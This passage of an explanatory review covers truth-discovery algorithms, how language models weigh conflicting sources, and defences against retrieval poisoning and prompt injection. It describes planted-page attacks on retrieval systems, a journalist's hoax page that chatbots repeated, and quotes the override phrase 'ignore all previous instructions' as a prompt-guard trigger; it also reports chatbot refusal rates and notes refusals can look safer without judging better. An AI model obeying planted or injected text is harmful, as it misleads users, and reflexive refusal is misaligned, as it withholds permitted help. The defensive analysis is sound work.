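Until fact-checkers reach a story, a system has only the reports themselves, which often conflict. Database researchers faced the same problem years before chatbots, when websites listed different prices, birthdays and job titles for the same items and people. They developed truth-discovery algorithms, which rate sources by how well they match one another. Some defences against planted documents now use a similar method. It works well for settled facts but less well for surprising ones, because the first accurate report has no other source to match.

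### Trust based on agreement

TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, rests on two ideas. A website deserves trust if its facts are probably true, and a fact is probably true if trusted websites give it. Each depends on the other, so the algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between them. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the same idea to the web at Google. The basic procedure they build on has four steps:

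1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80 per cent.
2. For each question, calculate how probable each competing answer is, given the accuracy of the sources that support it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 2 assumes that each question has one true answer and *n* false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A* and any particular false one with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. If the sources are independent, each one multiplies the odds of its answer, compared with an answer that nobody gave, by

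vote weight = *n* × *A* / (1 − *A*)

A source that is 80 per cent accurate has a weight of 40 when there are ten possible false answers, and two such sources that agree have a combined weight of 1,600.

This method can give a true scoop a low probability. In this example, three news sites answer the same four questions and disagree only on who the defence minister is. Site A names Ortiz, who took office this morning, while sites B and C still name her predecessor, Berg. The method gives Ortiz a weight of 40, Berg a weight of 1,600, and each of the nine answers that no site gave a weight of 1, so the probability of Ortiz is 40 out of 1,649, or 2.4 per cent.

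| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in site A | 80% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| Trust in sites B and C | 80% | 99.2% | more than 99.9% |
| Probability of Ortiz | – | 2.4% | 0.002% |

The second round made the true answer more than a thousand times less probable, even though no new evidence had arrived since the first. The algorithm gives every answer the same prior, so it doesn't penalise Ortiz for being surprising. Site A loses trust only because two other sites are out of date.

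The lost trust also affects the next story. If sites A and B disagree about something that site C doesn't cover, the system would have rated their answers equally probable at the start. After one round, it gives site A's answer a probability of about 2 per cent. Once sites B and C update their pages, a fresh run will give all three sites nearly perfect scores, but site A gets no credit for having been right first. If the system keeps its old scores or relies on old copies of pages, site A may not recover.

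One strength of the method is that an accurate but obscure site does better under it than under a method based on popularity. Dong and colleagues used a more elaborate version that separates a website's errors from those of the software that reads it. They applied it to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages. They then checked 100 websites with high scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

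The choice of reference facts is a weakness. In one variant, the researchers set the starting scores by comparing each source with Freebase, a public database, and counted an answer as false if Freebase had a different one. This is sensible for a date of birth, but when a new minister takes office, a site that names them is counted as wrong until somebody updates the database. The variant performed better in the researchers' tests, but those tests also used Freebase, so they couldn't have revealed this problem.

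### Copies that look like confirmation

The calculation treats sites B and C as independent, but one may have copied the other. Dong and colleagues at Google left open the problem of detecting copying across billions of pages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a real example, the Pravda network, a group of 150 websites covering 49 countries. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the network produces no original content and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. An algorithm that treated these sites as independent would count one source as 150.

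*Integrating Conflicting Data*, an earlier paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives a small example of how copied sources can mislead a majority vote. Five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five. The third is wrong about three, and the fourth and fifth copied from it, so a simple majority vote gets three employers wrong.

Their remedy is to look for shared mistakes. Accurate sources naturally agree on true answers, but two independent sources seldom make the same mistake. If ε is the error rate and *c* the share of its answers that a copier copies, the probability that two sources give the same false answer is

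independent: ε² / *n*

copying: ε*c* + (1 − *c*) × ε² / *n*

The likelihood ratios below assume an error rate of 20 per cent, ten possible false answers and a copier that copies 80 per cent of the time.

| The two sources give | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|
| The same true answer | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 40 |
| Different answers | 0.2 |

The third and fourth sources in the example share two true answers and three false ones, so the ratio in favour of copying is about 94,000. The first two share three true answers and differ on two, so their ratio is about 0.07, which is evidence against copying. Discounting the copies corrects two of the three mistakes, and giving more weight to the most accurate source corrects the third.

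But the algorithm labels answers false based on its own current estimate, which may be wrong. If two reporters independently name Ortiz while most sites name Berg, the algorithm treats their shared answer as false, and so as 40 to 1 evidence that one copied the other. The second report, which should have been strong confirmation, then loses most of its weight. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that very few observers can report first in a crisis, which makes the truth hard to estimate, and that no single truth-discovery method suits every situation.

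### Which sources language models favour

A language model that reads several pages can favour some of them without explicit trust scores. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. A model that considered only the text would choose each outlet about half the time. The larger models strongly favoured certain outlets, and mostly agreed on which ones.

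In a second test, the researchers had models choose among real articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet for each of 3,855 events. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but not the articles, the models' choices largely followed the names. Instructing the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

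Favouring some outlets can be reasonable, because an outlet's record is evidence about its next report. Some of the preferences also varied sensibly by subject. One model test paired journals with papers on different subjects, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of comparisons on health but 19 per cent on computer vision. However, the experiments didn't measure whether the favoured news outlets were more accurate, so they can't show whether the preferences were well calibrated. The models were also small by late-2026 standards.

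Models can also fail to recognise a source. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when it appeared under its full name, but in only 53 per cent when it appeared as @apfactcheck. A genuine outlet that breaks a story on social media may therefore get less weight than it would on its own website. Khan and colleagues also warn that attackers could imitate the names of favoured sources.

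Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed real reputations altogether. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed them to fictional sources. They then measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer:

source effect = *P*(answer, sources named) − *P*(answer, no sources named)

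Across 13 open-weight models, the overall order of preference was government, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered", although nothing in the records showed which record was right.

Repetition could reverse this order. The researchers set one government record against a claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways.

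| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical records, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One record that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical records from the same user | 30.0 points |

By Bayes' rule, a claim should gain weight when a second independent user makes it, but not when the same text is merely copied. Yet repeating the text had a large effect on the models, while adding a second name without repeating the text had a small one. This gives networks of copied sites an advantage, and two witnesses quoted in one article may count for less than one witness quoted in two.

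Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then retrained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with and without repeated records. This training, combined with an instruction about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences. It also brought the results for two separate users closer to those for a single record naming both, so the model probably gave less weight than before to a real second source.

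Developers can also give a model explicit credibility scores. Pan and colleagues (2024), cited by Schuster and colleagues, trained models to use credibility information when they write an answer. Hwang and colleagues (2024), cited by Khan and colleagues, developed a framework that estimates how reliable sources are and uses those estimates to guide the model's output. People can inspect and correct an explicit score more easily than a preference hidden in a model's weights. But if the scores come from agreement with other sources, what happened to site A will happen again.

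### Local, minority-language and first-hand sources

A village newspaper or an eyewitness may be the first to know about a flood but have almost no track record for a system to score. In Google's data, 74 per cent of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts, and only pages with at least five correctly extracted facts received trust scores. The researchers could combine pages from the same website, which helps a small newspaper with an archive but not a witness who has posted once.

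All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Most models slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the record, which helps local papers. An eyewitness with few followers is at a disadvantage both for being an individual and for having a small following.

Ranking governments above individuals is reasonable for a population figure, but in the first hour of a flood, an individual may be the only person there, and a government agency's page may date from last week. Schuster and colleagues consider institutional trust generally good, but they note that institutions can overshadow marginalised people who are more credible on a particular matter.

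Their experiments used only English, so they don't show how models treat minority-language outlets. Suzgun and colleagues' finding that English pages displaced Hindi ones suggests that search can leave out such outlets before a model weighs its sources. Chatbots can also help people find these sources. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital-literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, says a chatbot gave him the only existing rebuttal of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

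Automatically trusting local-language sources would be a poor correction. Research in *Nature*, cited by NPR, found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, apparently because the government controls so much of the Chinese-language press. NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

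### Voting on separate answers

Attackers can exploit a model that reads all its search results together, because one planted page can affect how the model uses the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, present a defence called RobustRAG. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) It separates the pages before the model sees them:

1. The software divides the retrieved pages into groups, which may contain just one page each.
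2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know".
3. The software combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each one.

A planted page can now corrupt only its own group's answer. For multiple-choice questions, step 3 can be a simple vote. Written answers need more care, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. One version therefore counts keywords, at most once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches

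threshold = the smaller of α × *n* and β

Here *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings the developer chooses. The model writes its final reply from the surviving keywords without seeing the pages again.

This design allows a mathematical guarantee. If an attacker can plant *k′* of the *k* pages, *k* − *k′* honest pages remain. In a simple vote, the planted pages cannot change the result if the leading answer among the honest pages is ahead by more than *k′* votes. With ten pages, two of them planted, an honest vote of 6 to 2 is safe, but at 5 to 3 the planted pages could produce a tie.

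On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly with no attack, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer for 38 per cent of the questions. Across the experiments, it reduced the success rate of two kinds of attack from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

The guarantee assumes the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved pages. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one planted page in ten, and argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a good search engine. Useful legitimate pages must also outnumber planted ones. Otherwise, they say, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the pages alone. They don't treat a page's date or search ranking as reliable, since attackers can manipulate both.

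*PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent defence, relies on a similar assumption. It combines answers from several small subsets of the retrieved texts. In its default test, one of the eight retrieved texts is planted (20 per cent, rounded down to a whole text).

### Ten pages, two of them new

An honest page can be out of date, and the vote doesn't account for this. Suppose Ortiz replaced Berg as defence minister this morning, and a search for the minister's name returns eight pages from before the appointment that name Berg and two from after it that name Ortiz. The vote would still pick Berg, by 8 to 2.

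The same search could have produced the same 8-to-2 vote a month earlier, when Berg really was minister, if eight genuine pages named Berg and an attacker had planted two naming Ortiz. A rule that uses only the answers must treat both cases alike, so if it rejects the two planted pages, it also rejects the two correct pages from the later search. With α set at 0.3 and β at 3, RobustRAG's keyword version would require a name to appear in three of the ten answers. It would delete "Ortiz" in both cases, so her name would never reach the model that writes the final reply.

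The system can resolve the conflict by comparing the pages' dates. The eight older pages predate the reported appointment, so they provide almost no evidence about whether it happened. Without them, two pages name Ortiz and none name Berg. But a month earlier, ignoring the older pages would have left only the attacker's two pages, because planted pages are usually new too. The system must still decide whether the new pages are genuine.

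As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the minister has changed since the older pages appeared. Suppose also that each new page would report a change with probability 0.9 if it had happened and 0.01 if it had not. If the two pages are independent, the probability that Ortiz is minister is 99.8 per cent. Adding a 1 per cent chance that one attacker planted both lowers this to about 81 per cent. That justifies checking the ministry's own website, whereas the vote returns Berg.

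Voting does less harm when the older pages don't address the question. If the question is whether an earthquake struck this morning, the model should answer "I don't know" for each of the eight older pages. Those answers don't count, so *n* falls to 2, the threshold falls to 0.6, and both new reports pass. This works only if the model doesn't treat missing information as a "no", a mistake that fact-checking models often made in Wang and colleagues' tests. RobustRAG's good average on RealtimeQA suggests that old pages didn't often outvote new ones there, though an average can hide a few important failures.

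RobustRAG's other version, for longer answers, adds up the probabilities that the separate answers give to each possible next word. If the top two totals are too close, it uses the word the model would have chosen without any documents. When the documents support an old fact and a new one about equally, the output therefore depends on what the model learned in training, which is more likely to include the old fact.

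### Clustering and self-checking

Attackers who plant several pages for the same question often produce similar texts, because each page has to match the question closely enough for the search to find it. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses this similarity to detect planted pages. It converts each retrieved page into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another, then sorts the pages into two clusters using a standard method called K-means. It treats an unusually dense cluster as suspicious. It also compares the pages' wording, which helps it avoid discarding genuine pages when only one page is planted. In the second stage, the model draws on its own knowledge as well as the remaining pages.

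Voting favours pages that agree with each other, but clustering can treat close agreement as a sign that pages were planted. Both methods could filter out early news coverage. If two newspapers print the same agency report about Ortiz, there are too few pages to win the vote, and they are similar enough to look planted. The report may still be true, since the similarity shows only that the two pages aren't independent. It would be better to count them as one report and keep it.

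The second stage, a self-check, helps when the model's memory contains the right answer. A planted page claiming that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain should fail this check. For an event after the model's knowledge cutoff, memory contains either no answer or an outdated one, so the self-check could reject a true report that passed the clustering stage.

### False alarms about hidden instructions

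Other screens, called *prompt guards*, are classifiers that look for prompt injections. Many attacks contain phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", so a guard may learn to react to the word "ignore".

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject, a set of harmless inputs containing words common in attacks. Four open-source guards, from Deepset, Fmops, Meta and ProtectAI, each classified fewer than 60 per cent of these inputs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The paper's own guard, also called InjecGuard, did significantly better, so detecting attacks doesn't require a high rate of false alarms. These figures are from 2024 and don't indicate the error rates of classifiers in current commercial products.

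Corrections and urgent updates often contain the same words as prompt injections, such as "disregard" and "ignore". A newspaper may ask readers to disregard its earlier report, and a fire service may tell residents to ignore the previous evacuation map. An article about prompt injections may have to quote one. A guard that reacts to such words would tend to block the pages that announce a change.

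If attacks are rare, most of what such a guard flags will be false alarms, as with the detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Blocking many harmless pages may still be worthwhile for an agent that can send money, but probably not for a chatbot that only answers questions about the news.

### What happens without enough screening

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort it can take to plant a false claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes publishing an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest he had invented. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, this took about 20 minutes. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini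 and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated the claims as fact.

Gizmodo notes that almost nobody had been searching for the topic, which made it easy to dominate. Voting would not have helped, because a single page wins when no other page competes with it. But the page was on a personal site with little traffic and praised its own author, which were both warning signs. Like Laplace's witness who had bet on ticket 79, Germain had an interest in that particular answer. A rule requiring a second independent source would have stopped the hoax. It would also have delayed a true report from a single eyewitness, although a delay would have done no harm for a hot dog ranking.

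Chatbots did better against state propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. One of the questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the monastery claim.

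NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries above those results failed more often. NPR counted search results as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers NPR marked as failures contained useful context.

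Some answers showed how weighing sources can help. When the researchers asked about the Taiwanese petition, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no public audit. Meta AI did less well with another story, attributing a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. Meta AI mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph. Here, a preference for established outlets became a weakness because the forger had impersonated one.

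The NPR result is good evidence that chatbots can resist false stories, but every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied every unusual claim would have done very well. NewsGuard also had a fact-check for each narrative, so the chatbots may often have had a published rebuttal to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as is often the case in the first hours of a story.

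Results also vary by product and topic. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk ten pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time.

Refusing to answer can make a system look safer without making it better at judging claims. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), chatbots in NewsGuard's audits declined to answer 31 per cent of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, when they could search the live web. The share of replies that repeated a falsehood rose from 18 to 35 per cent. If every other reply was a correct rebuttal, rebuttals rose from 51 to 65 per cent, so search replaced refusals with right and wrong answers in roughly equal numbers.

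In a trial that asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims its staff were checking, Full Fact found that the chatbots both accepted false claims and rejected true ones. Most of the 39 major errors it identified in five months were false acceptances, such as treating an AI-generated picture of an aeroplane window as real, partly because fact-checkers mostly choose false claims to check. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Grok corrected an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani after Full Fact's article appeared, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor of New York. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

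## How a language model weighs a document against its memory

Even when a page gets through the search, the ranking and the screens, the model can still answer from its own memory instead. Researchers call a contradiction between a document and the model's memory a *knowledge conflict*, and they have studied it mostly with documents they falsified themselves.

### The standard experiment

The usual experiment has four steps:

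1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, which stands for its memory.
2. Write or alter a document so that it supports a different answer.
3. Ask the question again with the document in view.
4. Record whether the model gives its old answer, the document's answer or something else.

An early version comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. They summarised the results with a *memorisation ratio*:

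memorisation ratio = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

Here *o* is how often the model gives the original answer and *s* is how often it gives the substitute from the document. If a model answers "Germany" 30 times, "Taiwan" 60 times and something else 10 times, its ratio is 30 / (30 + 60), or 33 per cent. As *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the ratio is hard to interpret when the model may never have learned the original answer, since that alone could produce a low value.

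Researchers use false documents for practical reasons. Models are usually right about the facts they have learned best, so a document that contradicts one of these is usually wrong. Falsifying a document also lets researchers change one detail and keep the rest. To use a true document that contradicts a model's memory, they need a fact that the model gets wrong or that changed after its training cutoff, and a collection of such facts becomes outdated when developers train the next model.

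Studies differ in which answer they count as correct. Longpre and colleagues wanted systems to report what a passage says, so they counted "Taiwan" as correct, whereas studies of resistance to misinformation count "Germany". A model could get a perfect score under the first rule by accepting every document, or under the second by ignoring every document. But a model that ignored every document would also reject accurate reports of coups, resignations and product recalls since its training cutoff.

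### Stubborn or receptive

The models that Longpre and colleagues tested often gave an answer they had memorised instead of the one in the document. One model trained on news questions did this up to 75 per cent of the time. On familiar questions, the memorisation ratio rose from below 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Adding falsified passages to the training data nearly eliminated this behaviour. It also made one model better at answering from unaltered news passages, raising its accuracy from 21.4 to 25.8 per cent.

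Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They noticed that swapping a name leaves a passage incoherent. For example, text that calls London the capital of the United States may still mention the Washington Monument. So they had ChatGPT write a complete, fluent passage for each false answer. Models that had rejected the name swaps mostly accepted these passages. When all the documents contradicted the model's memory, ChatGPT kept its original answer 3.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 8.9 per cent of the time.

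*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) supports the importance of coherence with a larger comparison, covering 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Replacing a one-line false statement with a fluent passage made every model more likely to adopt the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Genuine news reports are usually coherent, so tests with crude swaps probably exaggerate how often models would reject such reports, although coherence helps well-written forgeries just as much.

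In the study by Xie and colleagues, the model's memory was sometimes wrong and the document contradicting it was true. For example, the model remembered Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, while the document correctly named Otto Preminger. The memorisation ratios combine these cases with those in which the document was false, so they can't show whether the models treated the two differently.

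### Distance and confidence

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both kinds of error in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. They gave six models a document containing either the correct answer or an altered one. They made alterations ranging from subtle to absurd, multiplying numbers by anything from 0.1 to 10 and changing names such as "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

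When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 61 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31 per cent. When only the document was right, the six models adopted its answer between 79 and 90 per cent of the time. They kept their wrong answer in 4 to 7 per cent of these cases and gave a third answer in the rest. The standard instructions told the models to use the document, so they may have adopted some of the false answers more because they were following instructions than because they judged the document to be right.

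Models adopted a document's claim less often the further it was from the answer they gave without the document. On its own, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, as 20 milligrams. When documents gave other figures, it adopted the true figure of 30 and a false figure of 45, but not 3 or 300. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, adoption fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the topic.

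A model scores better on ClashEval if it discounts claims that are far from what it remembers, because the researchers invented the most extreme ones. Outside the test, a regulator might cut a drug's maximum dose to a tenth of its previous level after a series of deaths. The true announcement would look much like the false document that gave the dose as 3 milligrams.

A model can also be overconfident. When GPT-4o answered questions about news without a document, it gave its answers an average probability of 47 per cent, but only 9 per cent were right. (This measure averages over the pieces of each answer, so it may overstate confidence in the whole.) With the right document, it still answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly. The answers were numbers, such as a basketball player's points total, and few would have conflicted with a strong belief held by the model.

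Wu and colleagues then tried a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the document, each ranked against its usual level, and keeps the more confident answer. They report errors as shares of a test weighted equally between the two kinds of conflict, so the table doubles those shares to give the error rate within each kind. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives the share of conflicting documents that must be false before the correction prevents more errors than it causes, if both errors are equally harmful and third answers are ignored.

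| Model | False claims adopted | True claims overridden by memory | Break-even share of false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% → 22% | 6% → 29% | 37% |
| Llama 3 | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% | 52% |

The correction raised overall accuracy by about 15 points for each model, but half of the test's conflicts involved a false document. If a good search engine returned a false document in only one in ten conflicts, the correction would make all three models less accurate.

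Extra documents reduced the adoption of true claims as well as false ones. Adding four related documents lowered Claude Opus's adoption of a correct claim from 90 to 78 per cent, and GPT-4o's adoption of false claims from 58 to 38 per cent.

### Three situations

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed three situations, or regimes. In the first, the model sees a document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer, so the document's quality should matter most. In the second, the model's remembered answer and the document compete openly, so the strength of the memory matters most. In the third, the instructions determine which source the model should follow.

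To test the framework, Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, grouped by the subject's Wikipedia page views. Each document was one sentence that confidently stated a randomly chosen wrong answer. For the second situation, the model first answered the question in the conversation, then read that a new source disagreed. For the third, Jeripity Venkata instructed the model to use either only the document or only its own knowledge on 100 of the questions. The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer.

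| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, every model followed it 100 per cent of the time.

The middle column resembles a conversation in which a chatbot denies an event and the user then pastes in a news report. The document was less persuasive to most models if they had already answered. For GPT-5.5, this effect appeared when its own reply was in the conversation, but almost disappeared when it was only told that it had answered.

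Models in this situation also relied on memory more for famous subjects than for obscure ones. Claude adopted the false answer for 95 per cent of the most obscure subjects and 72 per cent of the most famous. Llama's rate fell from 85 to 54 per cent, while Gemini's hardly changed. This pattern is worrying for news, because the most important reports often concern famous people and countries. Even a strong memory of who governs a country becomes unreliable when the government changes, unlike a memory of who directed a film, which should stay reliable. The study can't measure this difference, because its facts were mostly stable and its documents were false.

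The framework attributes the disagreement between Longpre and Xie to coherence. The evidence for this comes from the earlier studies, because the new experiment did not vary document quality. Direct comparisons by Xie and by Fouilhé make the explanation credible, but Longpre's models were also much smaller and trained differently, which could also contribute to the disagreement.

Jeripity Venkata's explanation of a third result is less convincing. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that models trained to read many passages answered from memory less than 3.6 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 8.5 per cent on another. Jeripity Venkata proposes that a large volume of evidence overwhelms memory, but these models may just have learned in training that the passages usually contain the answer. Longpre and colleagues found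 that models relied less on memory when their training passages were more relevant.

### Instructions and wording

Instructions don't always control a model as completely as in that experiment. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used questions for which real sources support more than one answer, such as what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. For each of six models, they found the answer it consistently favoured and prepared three kinds of passage. One agreed with that answer. Another, also from a real source, argued plausibly for a different one. For the third, GPT-4o rewrote the passage to be implausible, for example by attributing the grooves to a dance party.

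Plausible passages influenced GPT-5.2 even when it was told to disregard them and answer from memory. The model gave its favoured answer 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when the contradiction was plausible.

When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one. This result is closer to the problem of surprising news, because the model often gave another answer even though it was told to report what the document said.

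The same bias can affect a model that grades these tests. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 answers and compared its verdicts with people's. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people and 0.90 between the people. In one case, a model correctly reported that a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader trained before a coup could similarly mark down a correct answer about the new president.

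Small changes in wording can matter as much as explicit instructions. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then prompted them for the capital. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when asked an ordinary question, but it did so 95 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the same false statement and ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

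When a paragraph about plant cells was inserted between the statement and the question, one small model's rate of adopting the false capital rose from 29 to 93 per cent. In some other models, the rate fell by up to 39 percentage points. Stating the false claim twice raised the rate to between 85 and 97 per cent in the Pythia models. The smallest Pythia model was almost as likely to prefer "London" when the statement said that the capital was *not* London as when it said that it was, which suggests that the model was largely copying a nearby name.

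Larger models relied more on memory overall, but other trends varied. In 17 of the 31 models, the remembered capital was more likely to prevail over the document's for more frequently mentioned countries, but the largest model showed no such effect. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced the share of answers from memory by an average of 13 points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.

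### Arguments without a right answer

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how documents affect a model's position on matters of opinion, which factual tests can't show. They took 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, on topics from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They asked models for a position with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for both. They tested five models on all the issues and four more on the ten most disputed.

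Models generally moved towards the side with more arguments, and one argument could have a large effect. After reading only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed it every time. When it read one supporting argument along with three critical ones, it opposed the law only 6.7 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83 per cent of trials without arguments, but it never refused after reading arguments, even a balanced set.

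The researchers combined these changes into an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100, counting only those that reversed the model's usual position. Grok 3 scored highest on the disputed issues, at 10.6, and Claude Opus 4 scored highest on the full set, at 7.1. The score gives reversals after balanced arguments three times the weight of reversals after one-sided arguments. Equally strong arguments on both sides should usually leave a well-founded opinion roughly unchanged, so a high score may partly reflect instability. The researchers say there is no correct value for the score.

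### Inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next word. When a document contradicts what the model has memorised, some heads raise the probability of the document's answer and others raise the probability of the memorised one.

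Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, scored each attention head on its influence on the document's answer and on the remembered answer. They called the top 5 per cent for the document's answer *context heads* and the top 5 per cent for the remembered answer *memory heads*. Both kinds were in the middle and later layers. They concluded that the conflict arises where the model combines information from the document with information from its memory. If the heads had fixed roles, a developer could make a model rely more on documents by switching off its memory heads.

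A head's role can change with the text the model is given. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Half of the context heads that were most influential when the conflicting text simply swapped a name favoured memory when the text was a coherent passage. A developer who adjusted these heads using swapped-name texts could therefore make the model less responsive to a well-written news report. The paper concludes that a single component can carry information from both the context and memory, and that its effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

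Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the layer at which one answer becomes more probable than the other. They used the *logit lens*, which converts each layer's output into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In every model family they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This result shows where the answers separate but doesn't explain why one wins. None of these three studies found a component that represents how reliable a source is, which a model would need to weigh testimony properly.

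### Discounting or bias

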